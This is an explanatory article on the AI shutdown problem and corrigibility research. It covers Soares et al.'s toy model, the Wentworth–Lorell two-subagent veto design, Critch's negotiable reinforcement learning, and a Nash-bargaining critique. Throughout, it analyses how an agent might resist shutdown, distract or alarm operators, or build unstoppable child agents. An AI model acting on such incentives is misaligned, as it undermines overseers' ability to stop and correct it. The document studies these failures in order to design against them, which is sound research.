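# Two-subagent negotiation designs for the shutdown problem

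## The shutdown problem and its two-step model

The shutdown problem is how to design a useful artificial agent that shuts down when humans press a button and neither prevents nor causes the pressing. It spans AI safety and decision theory, the study of how agents choose under uncertainty. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) formulated the problem as a toy model with two actions and one button, which much later work starts from. They concluded that nothing they had tried met all their requirements. Later proposals include one from John Wentworth and David Lorell in January 2024, which builds the AI from two parts with different goals and gives each part a veto over every action.

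The shutdown problem arises when an agent has a goal, understands that shutdown would cut short its pursuit of that goal, and can do something about it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Such an agent could resist without fighting over the switch. It could copy itself to another server or persuade the programmers not to press it. Many AI systems don't raise this problem. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which does not know that anyone could switch it off and could not stop them anyway.

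Soares and colleagues object to penalising tampering because a penalty leaves the motive in place, and an agent with the motive will look for ways of influencing its programmers that the definition of tampering does not cover. They would prefer an agent that never looks for such ways. Thornley has a similar worry about training. An agent that has learned from examples not to block the button may have learned only not to block it in those particular ways, and could still set up a decoy button. He argues that nobody understands these systems well enough to tell whether an agent has learned the broader lesson.

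### The model

The agent takes a first action. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which before taking a second action. Either action can consist of many smaller ones, such as writing the software that will run all the machinery on a building site.

For each possible first action, the agent has a probability that a press will follow. These probabilities can differ between actions, which is how the model represents manipulation.

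The model takes two utility functions as given, each of which assigns a number to every complete course of events, higher for better. The first, u1, is the programmers' attempt to specify the task. The shutdown button exists because u1 may be wrong. The second, u2, rewards shutting down. In the simplest version, u2 has only two values, a high one if the agent's second action is to shut down and a low one otherwise.

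The model takes u2 as given, which Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. If an agent in charge of heavy machinery let go of the controls at once, it might endanger people nearby. If it had to dismantle everything it had begun to build, parts of the agent would have to keep running for hours or days, so it is unclear what "off" should mean.

The second action is easy to choose because the agent has already seen whether the button was pressed and can maximise u1 or u2 accordingly. All the difficulty is in the first action, which the agent chooses when it doesn't yet know whether the button will be pressed and can still influence whether it is.

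### What a solution has to do

Soares and colleagues ask five things of the agent's combined utility function:

1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring the press about in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
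5. Otherwise, it maximises u1.

The requirement about other agents is easy to overlook. Suppose the AI on the building site writes control software for the cranes and leaves out the shutdown command to save an hour. When the programmers press the button, the AI stops but the cranes keep running. The control software is a child agent, meaning a separate system that the AI creates. (Soares and colleagues call this a "subagent", a word that Wentworth and Lorell use for the parts inside a single AI.) An agent that pursued only u1 until the button was pressed would have good reason to build child agents that resist shutdown, because they would keep producing u1 after it stopped. This is also why u2, in the fuller version of the model, has to depend on the first action as well as on whether the original machine turns itself off.

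Wentworth and Lorell want three properties: the agent responds to the button, does not manipulate it, and wants its child agents, and their child agents in turn, to do the same. Thornley instead requires response, non-manipulation and competence, and leaves child agents out of the definition. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses the same three conditions as Thornley. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the requirement that the agent not cause the button to be pressed, because an agent whose actions are leading to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

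The five requirements don't include keeping the button in working order. Soares and colleagues count a tendency to repair broken safety measures as part of corrigibility, their word for an agent's cooperation with attempts to correct it, but they don't require this tendency in the toy model. Wentworth and Lorell say that their design gives the AI no active reason to maintain the button.

### Why switching utilities is not enough

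The natural first try is to score the outcome by u1 if the button stays unpressed and by u2 if someone presses it. Expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities, is enough to show what goes wrong.

*A pedagogical guide to corrigibility* illustrates the mechanism with a casino example. A coin flip that pays $100 or $10 is worth $55 on average. The casino offers to raise the chance of the large prize to 60 per cent if the player accepts a small prize of $9 instead of $10. The new gamble is worth $63.60 on average, so a player who maximises expected winnings takes it. It is sensible to give up a little value to make the better outcome more likely.

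The button is a gamble of the same kind. Say the agent can get 10 units of u1 if the button stays unpressed, and the chance of a press is one half if it simply gets on with its work. It could also distract the programmers, which costs 1 unit of work and cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. Or it could do something alarming, which also costs 1 unit and raises the chance to 0.9. What it chooses depends on the value the designers have put on shutting down after a press:

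| Value of shutting down | Work normally | Distract | Alarm | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 | Distract |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Work normally |
| 16 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 | Alarm |

The 8.5 in the top row, for instance, is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4. Soares and colleagues prove the general version in two theorems. For any action that lowers the chance of a press but also reduces u1, the agent prefers that action to behaving normally if the value of shutting down is low enough. For any action that raises the chance of a press but reduces u1, the agent prefers that action if the value of shutting down is high enough. They regard the second failure as potentially very dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately do harm to get the programmers to press it.

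With the numbers above, the agent won't manipulate anyone if the shutdown value is between 7.75 and 10.25, because it would lose more than it gained. This margin exists only because manipulating itself takes 1 unit off the agent's utility. If it took off only 0.1 units, the range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. A capable agent could presumably distract people with little effort, so the designers would have to match the two branches almost exactly.

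Designers would also have to keep the agent's expected utilities with and without a button press matched as its circumstances change. If an indifferent agent wins the lottery, it can do much more for u1 and has a reason to prevent the press. If its prospects collapse instead, it has a reason to cause the press. Utility indifference, a family of methods that goes back to Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2015 paper, adjusts the utilities to keep the two expected utilities equal.

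Thornley's three theorems state the difficulty without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. Under six conditions on its preferences and foresight, including that it does not mind manipulation as such, an agent that prefers the shutdown button unpressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause that. The other two theorems suggest that an agent with complete preferences (for any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent) will usually have a preference about the button if it is discriminating enough to be useful. They also suggest that the more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to get the button outcome it prefers later.

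Thorstad thinks Thornley's first theorem shows less than it seems to, because it describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and an agent that cares about what people want may prefer to comply once it has been asked. Thorstad is right that anyone who infers catastrophe from the theorem must also argue that the agent will not care. His point does not help much inside the toy model, though, because u1 is fixed there and may be wrong. An agent with the wrong u1 can understand that the humans object without giving their objection any weight in its calculations.

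### Conditioning and intervening

If the agent manipulates because it can change the probability that the button is pressed, one possible fix is to have it choose its first action as though the button's state were already settled. There are two ways to do this, and they give very different results.

Suppose a shopkeeper goes home early on three days in ten and turns her door sign to "closed" when she does. A passer-by who sees the sign can be sure that she has left. This is conditioning, which means learning a fact and updating beliefs about whatever usually goes with it. Now suppose a prankster turns the sign. Customers still walk away, because they are responding to the sign, but the chance that the shopkeeper has gone home is still three in ten. This is intervening, which is written with the do-operator as do(sign = closed). The do-operator sets a variable from outside, keeps its effects,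 and removes the influence of its usual causes.

Soares and colleagues describe a case in which conditioning goes wrong. A coin toss will give the agent 10 units of u1 on heads and nothing on tails. The agent can watch, or it can first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Suppose it ranks these options by their expected u1, conditional on the button staying unpressed, as one of their candidate agents in effect does. Watching is worth 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so building the arm is worth 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so causes it to be shut down on tails and doesn't make heads any more likely.

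Under do(button = unpressed), the trick stops working. The coin is still fair whatever the arm would have done, so both options are worth 5, and even a slight penalty for building the arm deters the agent. Soares and colleagues compared the fault to what critics of evidential decision theory (which ranks actions by conditioning on them) call "managing the news". They suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix it, but left the details to future work. In Wentworth and Lorell's design, one part of the AI plans under do(unpressed) and the other under do(pressed).

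### Committees with a veto

The idea of splitting the AI into parts came from a separate question, whether a rational system must have a single utility function. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth considered an agent that won't trade a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, or a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one. No utility function captures this refusal, but a committee of two does if one member likes mushroom, the other likes pepperoni, and both must consent to any change.

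Four years later he had changed his mind about how stable such a committee would be. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine themselves choosing a pizza together, with these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose John and David must agree on one topping and get cheese if they fail. Cheese is then the fallback outcome, and a veto is the power to bring it about. Neither will agree to a topping he likes less than cheese. Here both prefer every other topping to cheese, so the vetoes alone do not decide which topping they order. If John's utility for cheese were 2.5, he would block mushroom and anchovy, and David would have to accept pepperoni or sausage.

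In the post, John and David hold a pizza and receive random offers to swap it for another. John blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni, although both would like to go from mushroom to pepperoni. So they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability, and they choose the probabilities so that anchovy turns up as often as before. They end up with mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committee members who are free to make such deals will keep making them until the committee behaves like a single utility maximiser.

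This mattered for shutdown because of a proposal that Thornley had entered in a contest, the AI Alignment Awards, and set out again in *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*. He proposed training agents that have no preference between running for longer or shorter, and so no reason to fight over which they get. If a system with gaps in its preferences tends to remove those gaps by contract, it may also lose the safety they provide. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a version of this in which the agent never trades pressed outcomes for unpressed ones on balance, but still manipulates the button to shift probability towards the outcomes it prefers within one of the two groups. The name for this, trammelling, comes from a post by Sami Petersen.

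Wentworth and Lorell thank Thornley and Petersen for discussions and proposals that contributed to the 2024 design. The design keeps the committee and the veto but removes the gaps, so each member is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. It also relies on the members making contracts with each other, even though such contracts had seemed to make the earlier idea unworkable.

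## The Wentworth–Lorell design

Wentworth and Lorell proposed their design in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a blog post from January 2024. They wanted an agent that overcomes the obstacles Soares and colleagues ran into, in nearly the same toy model, so that others could find the next obstacles. They don't claim to solve the whole shutdown problem.

### Two subagents and a default action

The AI contains two subagents. Subagent 1, the continuation subagent, maximises u1, the ordinary task utility. Subagent 2, the shutdown subagent, maximises u2, the utility that rewards shutting down. They must agree on what the AI does at each step. If either refuses, the AI takes a default action that the designers chose beforehand, such as doing nothing. On the building site, subagent 1 might propose that the AI write control software for the cranes, and if subagent 2 objects, the cranes stand idle.

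The veto alone would not prevent manipulation. If the subagents planned with the real probability of a press, subagent 1 would often gain from distracting the programmers and subagent 2 from alarming them. Although they want opposite things, they could still trade. For example, if they don't yet know whether the AI will have a lot of work to do or very little, they could agree beforehand that it will distract the programmers in the first case and alarm them in the second. The overall chance of a press might stay the same, but the AI would manipulate people in both cases. This is the trammelling problem again, and *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* includes a guess that causality is the key to solving it.

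Wentworth and Lorell therefore have each subagent plan under a different intervention on the button:

- Subagent 1 maximises E[u1 | do(button = unpressed), observations].
- Subagent 2 maximises E[u2 | do(button = pressed), observations].

E is the expected value. The observations are what the AI has seen so far, and both subagents learn from them in the ordinary way. If the AI is about to insult the programmers, subagent 1 can predict that they will get angry and reach for the button, but it still plans as if the button will not be pressed. Subagent 2 plans as if the button will be pressed, even if the programmers are happy with the AI or asleep.

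The AI can still know how likely the programmers are to press the button. It could keep one accurate model of the world and give each subagent an edited copy to plan with. One comment under the proposal describes the subagents as acting as though they believed the altered model, with the do-operator as part of the planning process.

Wentworth and Lorell also make three assumptions about the negotiation:

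- The subagents can bargain with each other and sign contracts that bind them later.
- Both are strong, idealised reasoners.
- The default action is not the best possible outcome for either of them.

If doing nothing were the best outcome for subagent 2, it would veto everything and the AI would never do any work.

### The three claims

From this setup Wentworth and Lorell argue for three claims:

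1. The subagents bet all their influence on the button. Subagent 1 agrees that the AI will follow subagent 2's preferences if the button comes out pressed, and subagent 2 agrees to the reverse.
2. The AI's first action must be at least as good as the default action for both subagents, each judging by its own utility and its own assumption about the button.
3. The AI does not try to manipulate the button.

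The bet makes the AI respond to the button. Each subagent expects to gain from the bet and lose nothing, because it gives up control only in a case that its planning rules out. Once the button's state is settled, the AI fully pursues either u1 or u2.

The comparison with the default is meant to keep shutdown possible. Subagent 2 would presumably veto a child agent that pursues u1 whether or not the button is pressed, since that child would do worse than the default on u2. Wentworth and Lorell allow that the AI could still build a child agent that cares only about u1 if doing so somehow didn't lower u2.

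Wentworth and Lorell are least confident that the AI won't manipulate the button. Each subagent plans as though nothing in the world could affect the button, so neither has an obvious reason to try. But Wentworth and Lorell can't rule out that betting with outsiders who use ordinary probabilities for the button would give the AI a reason to manipulate it.

### Why control follows the button

Wentworth and Lorell argue for the bet in only a few sentences. The derivation here is a reconstruction of their reasoning.

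A plan has three parts: a first action a, a response r_U for when the AI sees the button unpressed, and a response r_P for when it sees the button pressed. Write V1 for the plan's value to subagent 1 and V2 for its value to subagent 2. Then

V1(a, r_U, r_P) = E[u1(a, unpressed, r_U) | do(unpressed)]

V2(a, r_U, r_P) = E[u2(a, pressed, r_P) | do(pressed)]

V1 does not depend on r_P, because subagent 1 plans as if that response will never be needed. For the same reason, V2 does not depend on r_U.

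Suppose the subagents are considering a plan under which the AI, on finding the button unpressed, does half the building work and then stops. Changing the plan so that the AI finishes the work would raise V1 and leave V2 unchanged. An agreement is efficient if no change would benefit one subagent without making the other worse off, so this plan is not efficient. Nor is a plan under which the AI keeps building for an hour after a press, because changing that response to whatever u2 ranks highest would raise V2 and leave V1 unchanged.

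Under every efficient agreement, therefore, the AI maximises u1 if the button is not pressed and u2 if it is, given its first action. The subagents only have to negotiate over that first action, which affects both V1 and V2.

The probability that the first action will lead to a press does not appear in V1 or V2. For the agent in the previous section that simply switched utilities, this probability multiplied the value of each branch, so the agent had reason to give up some utility to change it. Here, an action that only makes a press more or less likely changes neither value. If it also makes one of the subagents worse off, they can do better by dropping it. This is most of the argument that the design avoids manipulation. However, an action that the subagents choose for other reasons may still affect whether anyone presses the button, and they would not take that effect into account.

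The derivation assumes that the subagents reach an efficient agreement. This is reasonable to expect of strong reasoners who can sign contracts, because the changes above make neither of them worse off. Negotiations can still fail if each side holds out for a better first action. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell named a breakdown in bargaining as the one way their committee could end up with less than it might have had. They also noted that they had assumed the members share the same beliefs, and that members with different beliefs could bet with each other. The 2024 design deliberately gives the subagents different assumptions, so their contracts take the form of bets.

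### Agreements between people who disagree

The handover of control closely matches an earlier result about people who disagree on the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties who own a machine together, such as a couple with a household robot, but want different things and expect different things to happen.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. For each of them, a whole cake is worth 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. The robot's camera will give the cake either a red tint or a green one. Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will look red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet. Critch proves that if the robot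 instead looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities, at least one of them will expect less than 27, whatever the weights.

The weights have to change as the robot learns. Let w1 and w2 be the weights that the parties agree on at the start. After the machine has taken some actions and made some observations, an efficient policy maximises

w1 × P1(observations | do(actions)) × E1[U1] + w2 × P2(observations | do(actions)) × E2[U2]

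P1 and E1 are the first party's probabilities and expectations, U1 is its utility, and P2, E2 and U2 are the second party's equivalents. The machine evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs and gives more weight to whichever party predicted the observations better.

The two subagents are an extreme case. Subagent 1 plans as if the button will certainly stay unpressed, and subagent 2 as if it will certainly be down, so the formula gives these weights once the AI has looked:

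| What the AI sees | Weight on u1 | Weight on u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Button unpressed | w1 × 1 | w2 × 0 |
| Button pressed | w1 × 0 | w2 × 1 |

Until then the weights stay at w1 and w2, provided the subagents share a model of everything except the button. Setting the button from outside does not change the probability of anything that happens before it, so the subagents predict earlier events equally well and have nothing else to bet on.

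Milder disagreements don't always produce a bet for the whole stake. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 per cent sure about the tint, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and they would rather halve the cake. They prefer to gamble for all of it only if each is more than two-thirds sure. The subagents plan with certainty, so the size of the numbers in u1 and u2 does not affect the handover.

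A commenter on the proposal asked whether it would still basically work with 99.99 per cent in place of 100. For the handover, it usually would. Under the formula, if w1 and w2 were equal, subagent 2 would have 1/9,999 of subagent 1's weight after an unpressed button. It could still influence the second action, but only if it had more than 9,999 times as much utility at stake there. The designers would therefore have to check the relative scales of u1 and u2, which they can ignore at 100 per cent.

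Critch defines Pareto optimality slightly more loosely than the derivation above, counting a policy as optimal if no other policy is strictly better for both parties. Under that definition, one party may have zero weight, and the machine could then fail to optimize the branch that only this party values. The full handover needs either the stricter definition or some positive weight on each subagent.

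In one respect the subagents fit the theorem better than people do. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He calls this unrealistic when one party knows that the other has seen something she hasn't, because she should treat the other's opinion as evidence. The subagents disagree because the designers built them to, not because they have seen different evidence, so neither has anything to learn from the other's certainty.

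In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the shifting weights in a small simulation. A machine crosses a grid representing a frozen lake on behalf of two owners. Owner 1 wants it to reach one goal and believes every move succeeds. Owner 2 wants it to reach a different goal and believes one move in five goes astray.

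The researchers first ran the machine on a lake where moves never fail. It set off towards owner 2's goal. Owner 1 had thought each move certain to succeed, while owner 2 had thought success 80 per cent likely, so each success shifted the odds in owner 1's favour by a factor of 1.25. After eight successes, the odds had shifted by a factor of 1.25⁸, or about six, and the machine turned towards owner 1's goal. The researchers then ran it on a slippery lake, where its first move went astray. Owner 1 had given this no chance, so owner 1's weight fell to zero and the machine went to owner 2's goal. Observing the button also cuts a subagent's weight to zero at once, but either subagent can be the one affected.

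Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing owner expected to get throughout each run, because an owner whose prospects collapse may want to end the arrangement. On the slippery lake, owner 1's prospects collapsed at the first slip. On the other lake, owner 2's prospects stayed good until the machine turned.

The subagent that loses the bet on the button is in much the same position. If the button is not pressed, the AI still needs subagent 2's consent for its second action under the basic rule, and subagent 2 could threaten to veto it unless it gets some concession. The handover therefore works only if the contract has already removed that veto, so Wentworth and Lorell have to assume binding contracts as well as clever subagents.

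A further result of Critch's gives a picture of the AI as a whole. He shows that an efficient policy is also the best policy for one imaginary owner, who thinks that a weighted coin has decided both how the world works and what is worth wanting. For the shutdown design, take w1 and w2 to add up to 1. The coin then leaves the button unpressed and makes u1 count with probability w1, and it presses the button and makes u2 count with probability w2. The AI behaves like a single agent that gives a press the probability w2 and believes that nothing can change it. (Causal indifference, an older method, also values each button state under a do-operator.)

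One reply to the proposal reaches the same view from the argument of *Why Not Subagents?*. According to the reply, the whole agent should act like some kind of expected utility maximiser, but the probability it assigns to the button being pressed would mostly reflect the subagents' relative bargaining power. This agent's first action is the same whether the programmers are 1 per cent or 99 per cent likely to press the button.

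A workable agreement has to be Pareto optimal and also give each party at least as much as it would get without a deal. Critch points out that a machine that maximises one party's utility and ignores the other's can be Pareto optimal, but no sensible party would agree to be ignored. In the shutdown design, the veto is supposed to secure the no-deal minimum for each subagent.

### An example with four options

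This example uses made-up numbers to show how the veto and efficiency work together. The AI on the building site can do nothing, which is the default, or create a child agent to run the cranes. It can build the child agent with or without a shutdown command, and it can also pay to keep the operators away from the button.

| First action | V1 | V2 | What the subagents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Both prefer the stoppable child agent |
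| Create an unstoppable child agent | 100 | −50 | Subagent 2 vetoes it |
| Create a stoppable child agent | 90 | 5 | Both accept it |
| Create a stoppable child agent and keep operators from the button | 85 | 5 | They drop the extra measure, which benefits neither |

The unstoppable child agent is worth 100 to subagent 1, which plans as if nobody ever presses the button and so sees no benefit in giving up 10 units for a shutdown command. Subagent 2 plans as if someone does press it, in which case the cranes would keep moving and nobody could stop them. It would rather the AI did nothing, so it vetoes this option. The option is efficient, since no other gives subagent 1 as much as 100, so only the veto rules it out.

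Both subagents prefer the last option in the table, which includes the measures against the operators, to doing nothing, so neither would veto it if it were the only offer. But the measures use 5 units without helping either subagent, because the button stays up without them in subagent 1's plans and goes down despite them in subagent 2's. If the AI leaves them out, subagent 1 gains 5 units and subagent 2 loses nothing.

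An agent that merely switched utilities would pay for the measures if they cut the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, because its expected utility would rise from 47.5 to 77.

The reasoning behind the handover also helps to explain why the child agent would obey the button. What the child does after seeing an unpressed button affects only V1, and what it does after a press affects only V2. Leaving aside the cost of the shutdown command, the subagents therefore do best with a child that works if the button is unpressed and shuts down if it is pressed. They would want the same of any further agents that the child creates. But the cost makes subagent 1 prefer an unstoppable child, which the veto has to prevent.

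The example depends on subagent 2 getting 5 from the stoppable child agent. If subagent 2 got −1 instead, it would veto that option too, and the AI would do nothing. For the AI to do any work, that work must score higher than the default on u2, even though u2 is there to reward shutting down.

The veto also protects subagent 2 only on average. If the subagents can sign randomised contracts, as the members of the pizza committee did, they could agree to build the unstoppable child agent with a probability of 1 in 11 and the stoppable one otherwise. Subagent 2 would then expect (10 × 5 − 50) / 11 = 0, the same as from the default, so it would have no reason to refuse. Subagent 1 would expect about 90.9, slightly more than before. The contract is therefore efficient and neither subagent would veto it, despite the 9 per cent chance that it produces an agent that can't be shut down.

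Subagent 2 would hold out for something better if it had the bargaining power. A child agent whose shutdown command might fail is the same kind of gamble, so the gap can arise without anyone deliberately randomizing. The designers can narrow the gap by making u2 penalize an unstoppable child agent more heavily. If such an agent were worth −5,000 to subagent 2, it would accept at most a 1 in 1,001 chance of getting one. The design's safety therefore depends heavily on the numbers in u2, and Wentworth and Lorell do not say where these should come from.

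### Problems the authors set aside

Wentworth and Lorell say that nobody knows how to write u1 or u2, but they think the task may be easier than usual because u1 doesn't have to capture everything that people value. Developers could try simple goals and rely on the button if an experiment goes badly. They acknowledge that this only works if u2 is right from the start.

One commenter, who otherwise liked the proposal, doubted that developers could experiment so safely, because it seems easy for both utility functions to favour killing humans quickly for reasons unrelated to the button. The vetoes would not prevent this, because each subagent checks only whether its own utility function ranks a plan above the default. Wentworth and Lorell also concede that the AI would not particularly care if its actions happened to kill the operators as a side effect, just as it has no active reason to maintain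 the button.

The design also leaves open what counts as "pressed". The subagents need a shared definition to tell which of them controls the second action. Suppose an operator pushes the button but a loose wire stops the signal. If subagent 2 counts any push as a press and subagent 1 counts only a signal that arrives, each is entitled to control the second action by its own definition. Their shared definition also has to match the operators'. If both subagents counted only a signal that arrives, they would agree that the AI should carry on, even though the operator expected it to stop.

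The do-operator depends on the definition as well. "The button is pressed" fits many physical situations, including a finger pushing the button, a short circuit and a stray command in the software. To plan under do(pressed), subagent 2 needs a rule for choosing which of these to imagine. With a bad rule, it might imagine that the software registers a press but the child agents are never informed, and then plan for the wrong situation. Wentworth and Lorell ask how designers could make sure that the intervention changes what they intend, but they offer no method.

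Even a good definition of "pressed" may fail if the AI comes to describe the world in different terms as it learns more, which researchers call an ontology shift. The AI might at first think of the button as a single switch and later understand it as a message that passes through several computers, any of which can delay or alter it. The subagents would have signed their contract before this change. If they then translated "pressed" into the new terms differently, both could keep to the contract as they understood it and still disagree about who controls the AI.

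## Nash bargaining without counterfactuals

Wentworth and Lorell give both subagents a veto but don't say which of the acceptable plans they will settle on. Economists have a standard way to choose, the Nash bargaining solution, which A.H. applied to a task subagent and a shutdown subagent in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (25 January 2024). These subagents use ordinary probabilities for the button instead of the do-operator, and the AI they form still manipulates the button. A.H. does not offer this as a refutation of the Wentworth–Lorell design, and admits to not fully understanding its counterfactuals. But the post omits the do-operators and keeps much of the rest of the design, so it comes close to a test of how much the do-operators contribute.

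### The Nash solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating and can do so in more than one way. Each possible agreement gives them a pair of expected utilities, and they can also agree to a lottery between agreements. If they fail to agree, each gets a fixed no-deal utility, which in the shutdown design is the value of the default action. Four conditions narrow down the choice:

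- Measuring either person's utility on a different scale does not change the outcome.
- No other agreement would be better for both of them (Pareto optimality).
- Taking away options that they would not have chosen does not change the outcome.
- If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.

Only one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement with the largest product of gains,

(E[u1] − d1) × (E[u2] − d2)

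where d1 and d2 are the no-deal utilities.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap small possessions. The rule has Bill give up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, they would gain 14 and 4, which is a higher total but a lower product, 56. Ranking trades by total gain depends on the units of each person's utility, whereas doubling all of Jack's numbers would double every product and leave their order unchanged.

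The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. No other agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the first agreement would have a product above 1. All the agreements therefore fit inside a large symmetrical square on one side of the line where the gains add up to 2. If everything in the square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would select a gain of 1 each. Removing the options that aren't available can't change that choice.

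A generalised form drops the symmetry condition. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) reports that the economist Ehud Kalai showed the solution then maximises the product of the gains, each raised to a positive exponent, with the exponents adding up to 1. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) credits this form to Harsanyi and Selten as well. The exponents represent bargaining power. Someone with two thirds of it does as well as they would in a three-way negotiation alongside an identical twin. A.H. uses the symmetric version but expects the generalised one to have similar problems.

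### The two utility functions

A.H. keeps the toy model of Soares and colleagues, with a first action, a button and a second action. The task utility u1 depends only on the two actions and not on the button. The shutdown utility u2 has three possible values:

- cH if someone presses the button and the AI shuts down;
- cL if someone presses the button and the AI does anything else;
- cM if nobody presses the button, whatever the AI does.

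Both functions run from 0 to 1. The AI as a whole maximises the expected value of u1 × u2.

To make the AI shut down after someone presses the button, A.H. sets cL to 0 and cH above 0. Suppose cH is 1, and the work on a building site is worth 1 to the task subagent if the AI finishes it and 0.6 if the AI stops after its first action. After a press, the AI scores 1 × 0 = 0 if it carries on and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if it shuts down. Making the finished building more valuable would not change the AI's choice, because the AI would still multiply that value by 0.

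The interrupted work must be worth something, a condition that A.H. regards as undesirable. If half a building were worth nothing under u1, shutting down would score zero too, and the AI would have no reason to prefer it.

### Why the AI still manipulates the button

Write vB for the value of u1 × u2 if someone presses the button and the AI shuts down, and vN for its value if nobody does and the AI carries on. If p is the probability of a press, the AI expects

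p × vB + (1 − p) × vN

This has the same form as the expected utility of the agent that simply switches between utilities, which A.H. had analysed in *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility*. If vB is larger, the AI has a reason to cause a press, and if vN is larger, it has a reason to prevent one.

For the switching agent, an action that harms the task lowers utility only in the unpressed branch. Here u1 is a factor in both branches, so manipulation lowers the AI's utility whether or not anyone presses the button. A.H. checks whether this difference matters.

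The AI can still gain by alarming the operators, even when doing so lowers the value of both branches. Let cM be 0.4, so that vB = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and vN = 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and let the chance of a press be 0.1. If the AI works normally, its expected value is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42. Suppose alarming the operators raises the chance of a press to 0.3 and lowers vB and vN by 0.02 each. Its expected value is then 0.3 × 0.58 + 0.7 × 0.38 = 0.44, so it alarms them.

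A.H. works out how much an action must raise the probability of a press to be worth its cost. If the action lowers vB by ε and vN by Δ, the increase must be more than

(εp + Δ(1 − p)) / (vB − vN + Δ − ε)

as long as the pressed branch is still the better one after the losses. In the example this comes to 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1. The argument shows that such an action is always conceivable while p is below 1, though a particular building site might not offer one.

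The value of cM determines whether the AI has a reason to cause or prevent a button press. If cM were 1, vN would be 1 and the AI would try to keep people from the button. If cM were 0.6, the branches would have equal value and the AI would have no reason to interfere. But a different first action might leave the work worth only 0.3 when interrupted, and the branches would again differ in value. A.H. expects the values to match only by coincidence unless the designers use utility indifference.

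### Correcting the formula

A.H.'s formula differs slightly from Nash's. Nash multiplies the two people's expected gains, whereas A.H. multiplies their utilities in each outcome and then takes the expectation. Suppose a coin toss gives one person everything, worth 1, and the other nothing. The expected product is 0 because one of them always has nothing, while the product of the expected gains is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Nash explicitly allows a fair bargain to be a lottery in which only one person ends up gaining. A.H. mentions a description by Scott Garrabrant that follows Nash's order, and *The Geometric Expectation* also multiplies expected utilities. A.H. also leaves out the default action, so the formula uses utilities rather than gains.

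Nash's formula can be applied to the same example. If the AI works normally and shuts down after a press, the task subagent expects 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.96 and the shutdown subagent expects 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. If the AI alarms the operators, they expect about 0.84 and 0.58. (With 0.02 taken off each branch, interrupted work is now worth 0.58 to the task subagent and finished work 0.95.) The scores depend on what the default action is worth, so the table covers three cases. In the last two, the AI stands idle by default, which is worth nothing to the task subagent and leaves the chance of a press at 0.1.

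| What the AI maximises | Work normally | Alarm the operators |
|---|---|---|
| A.H.'s expected product | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| Product of expected gains, default worth 0 to both | 0.442 | 0.487 |
| The same, but idling does not count as shutting down (d2 = 0.36) | 0.096 | 0.185 |
| The same, but idling counts as shutting down (d2 = 0.46) | 0 | 0.101 |

The AI alarms the operators in every row, and the last row is the worst. The shutdown subagent already does as well with an idle machine as with one that works and then stops when told to, because u2 depends only on the button and the second action. This subagent can get more than the default only if a press becomes more likely, so any bargain from which both subagents gain must include manipulation.

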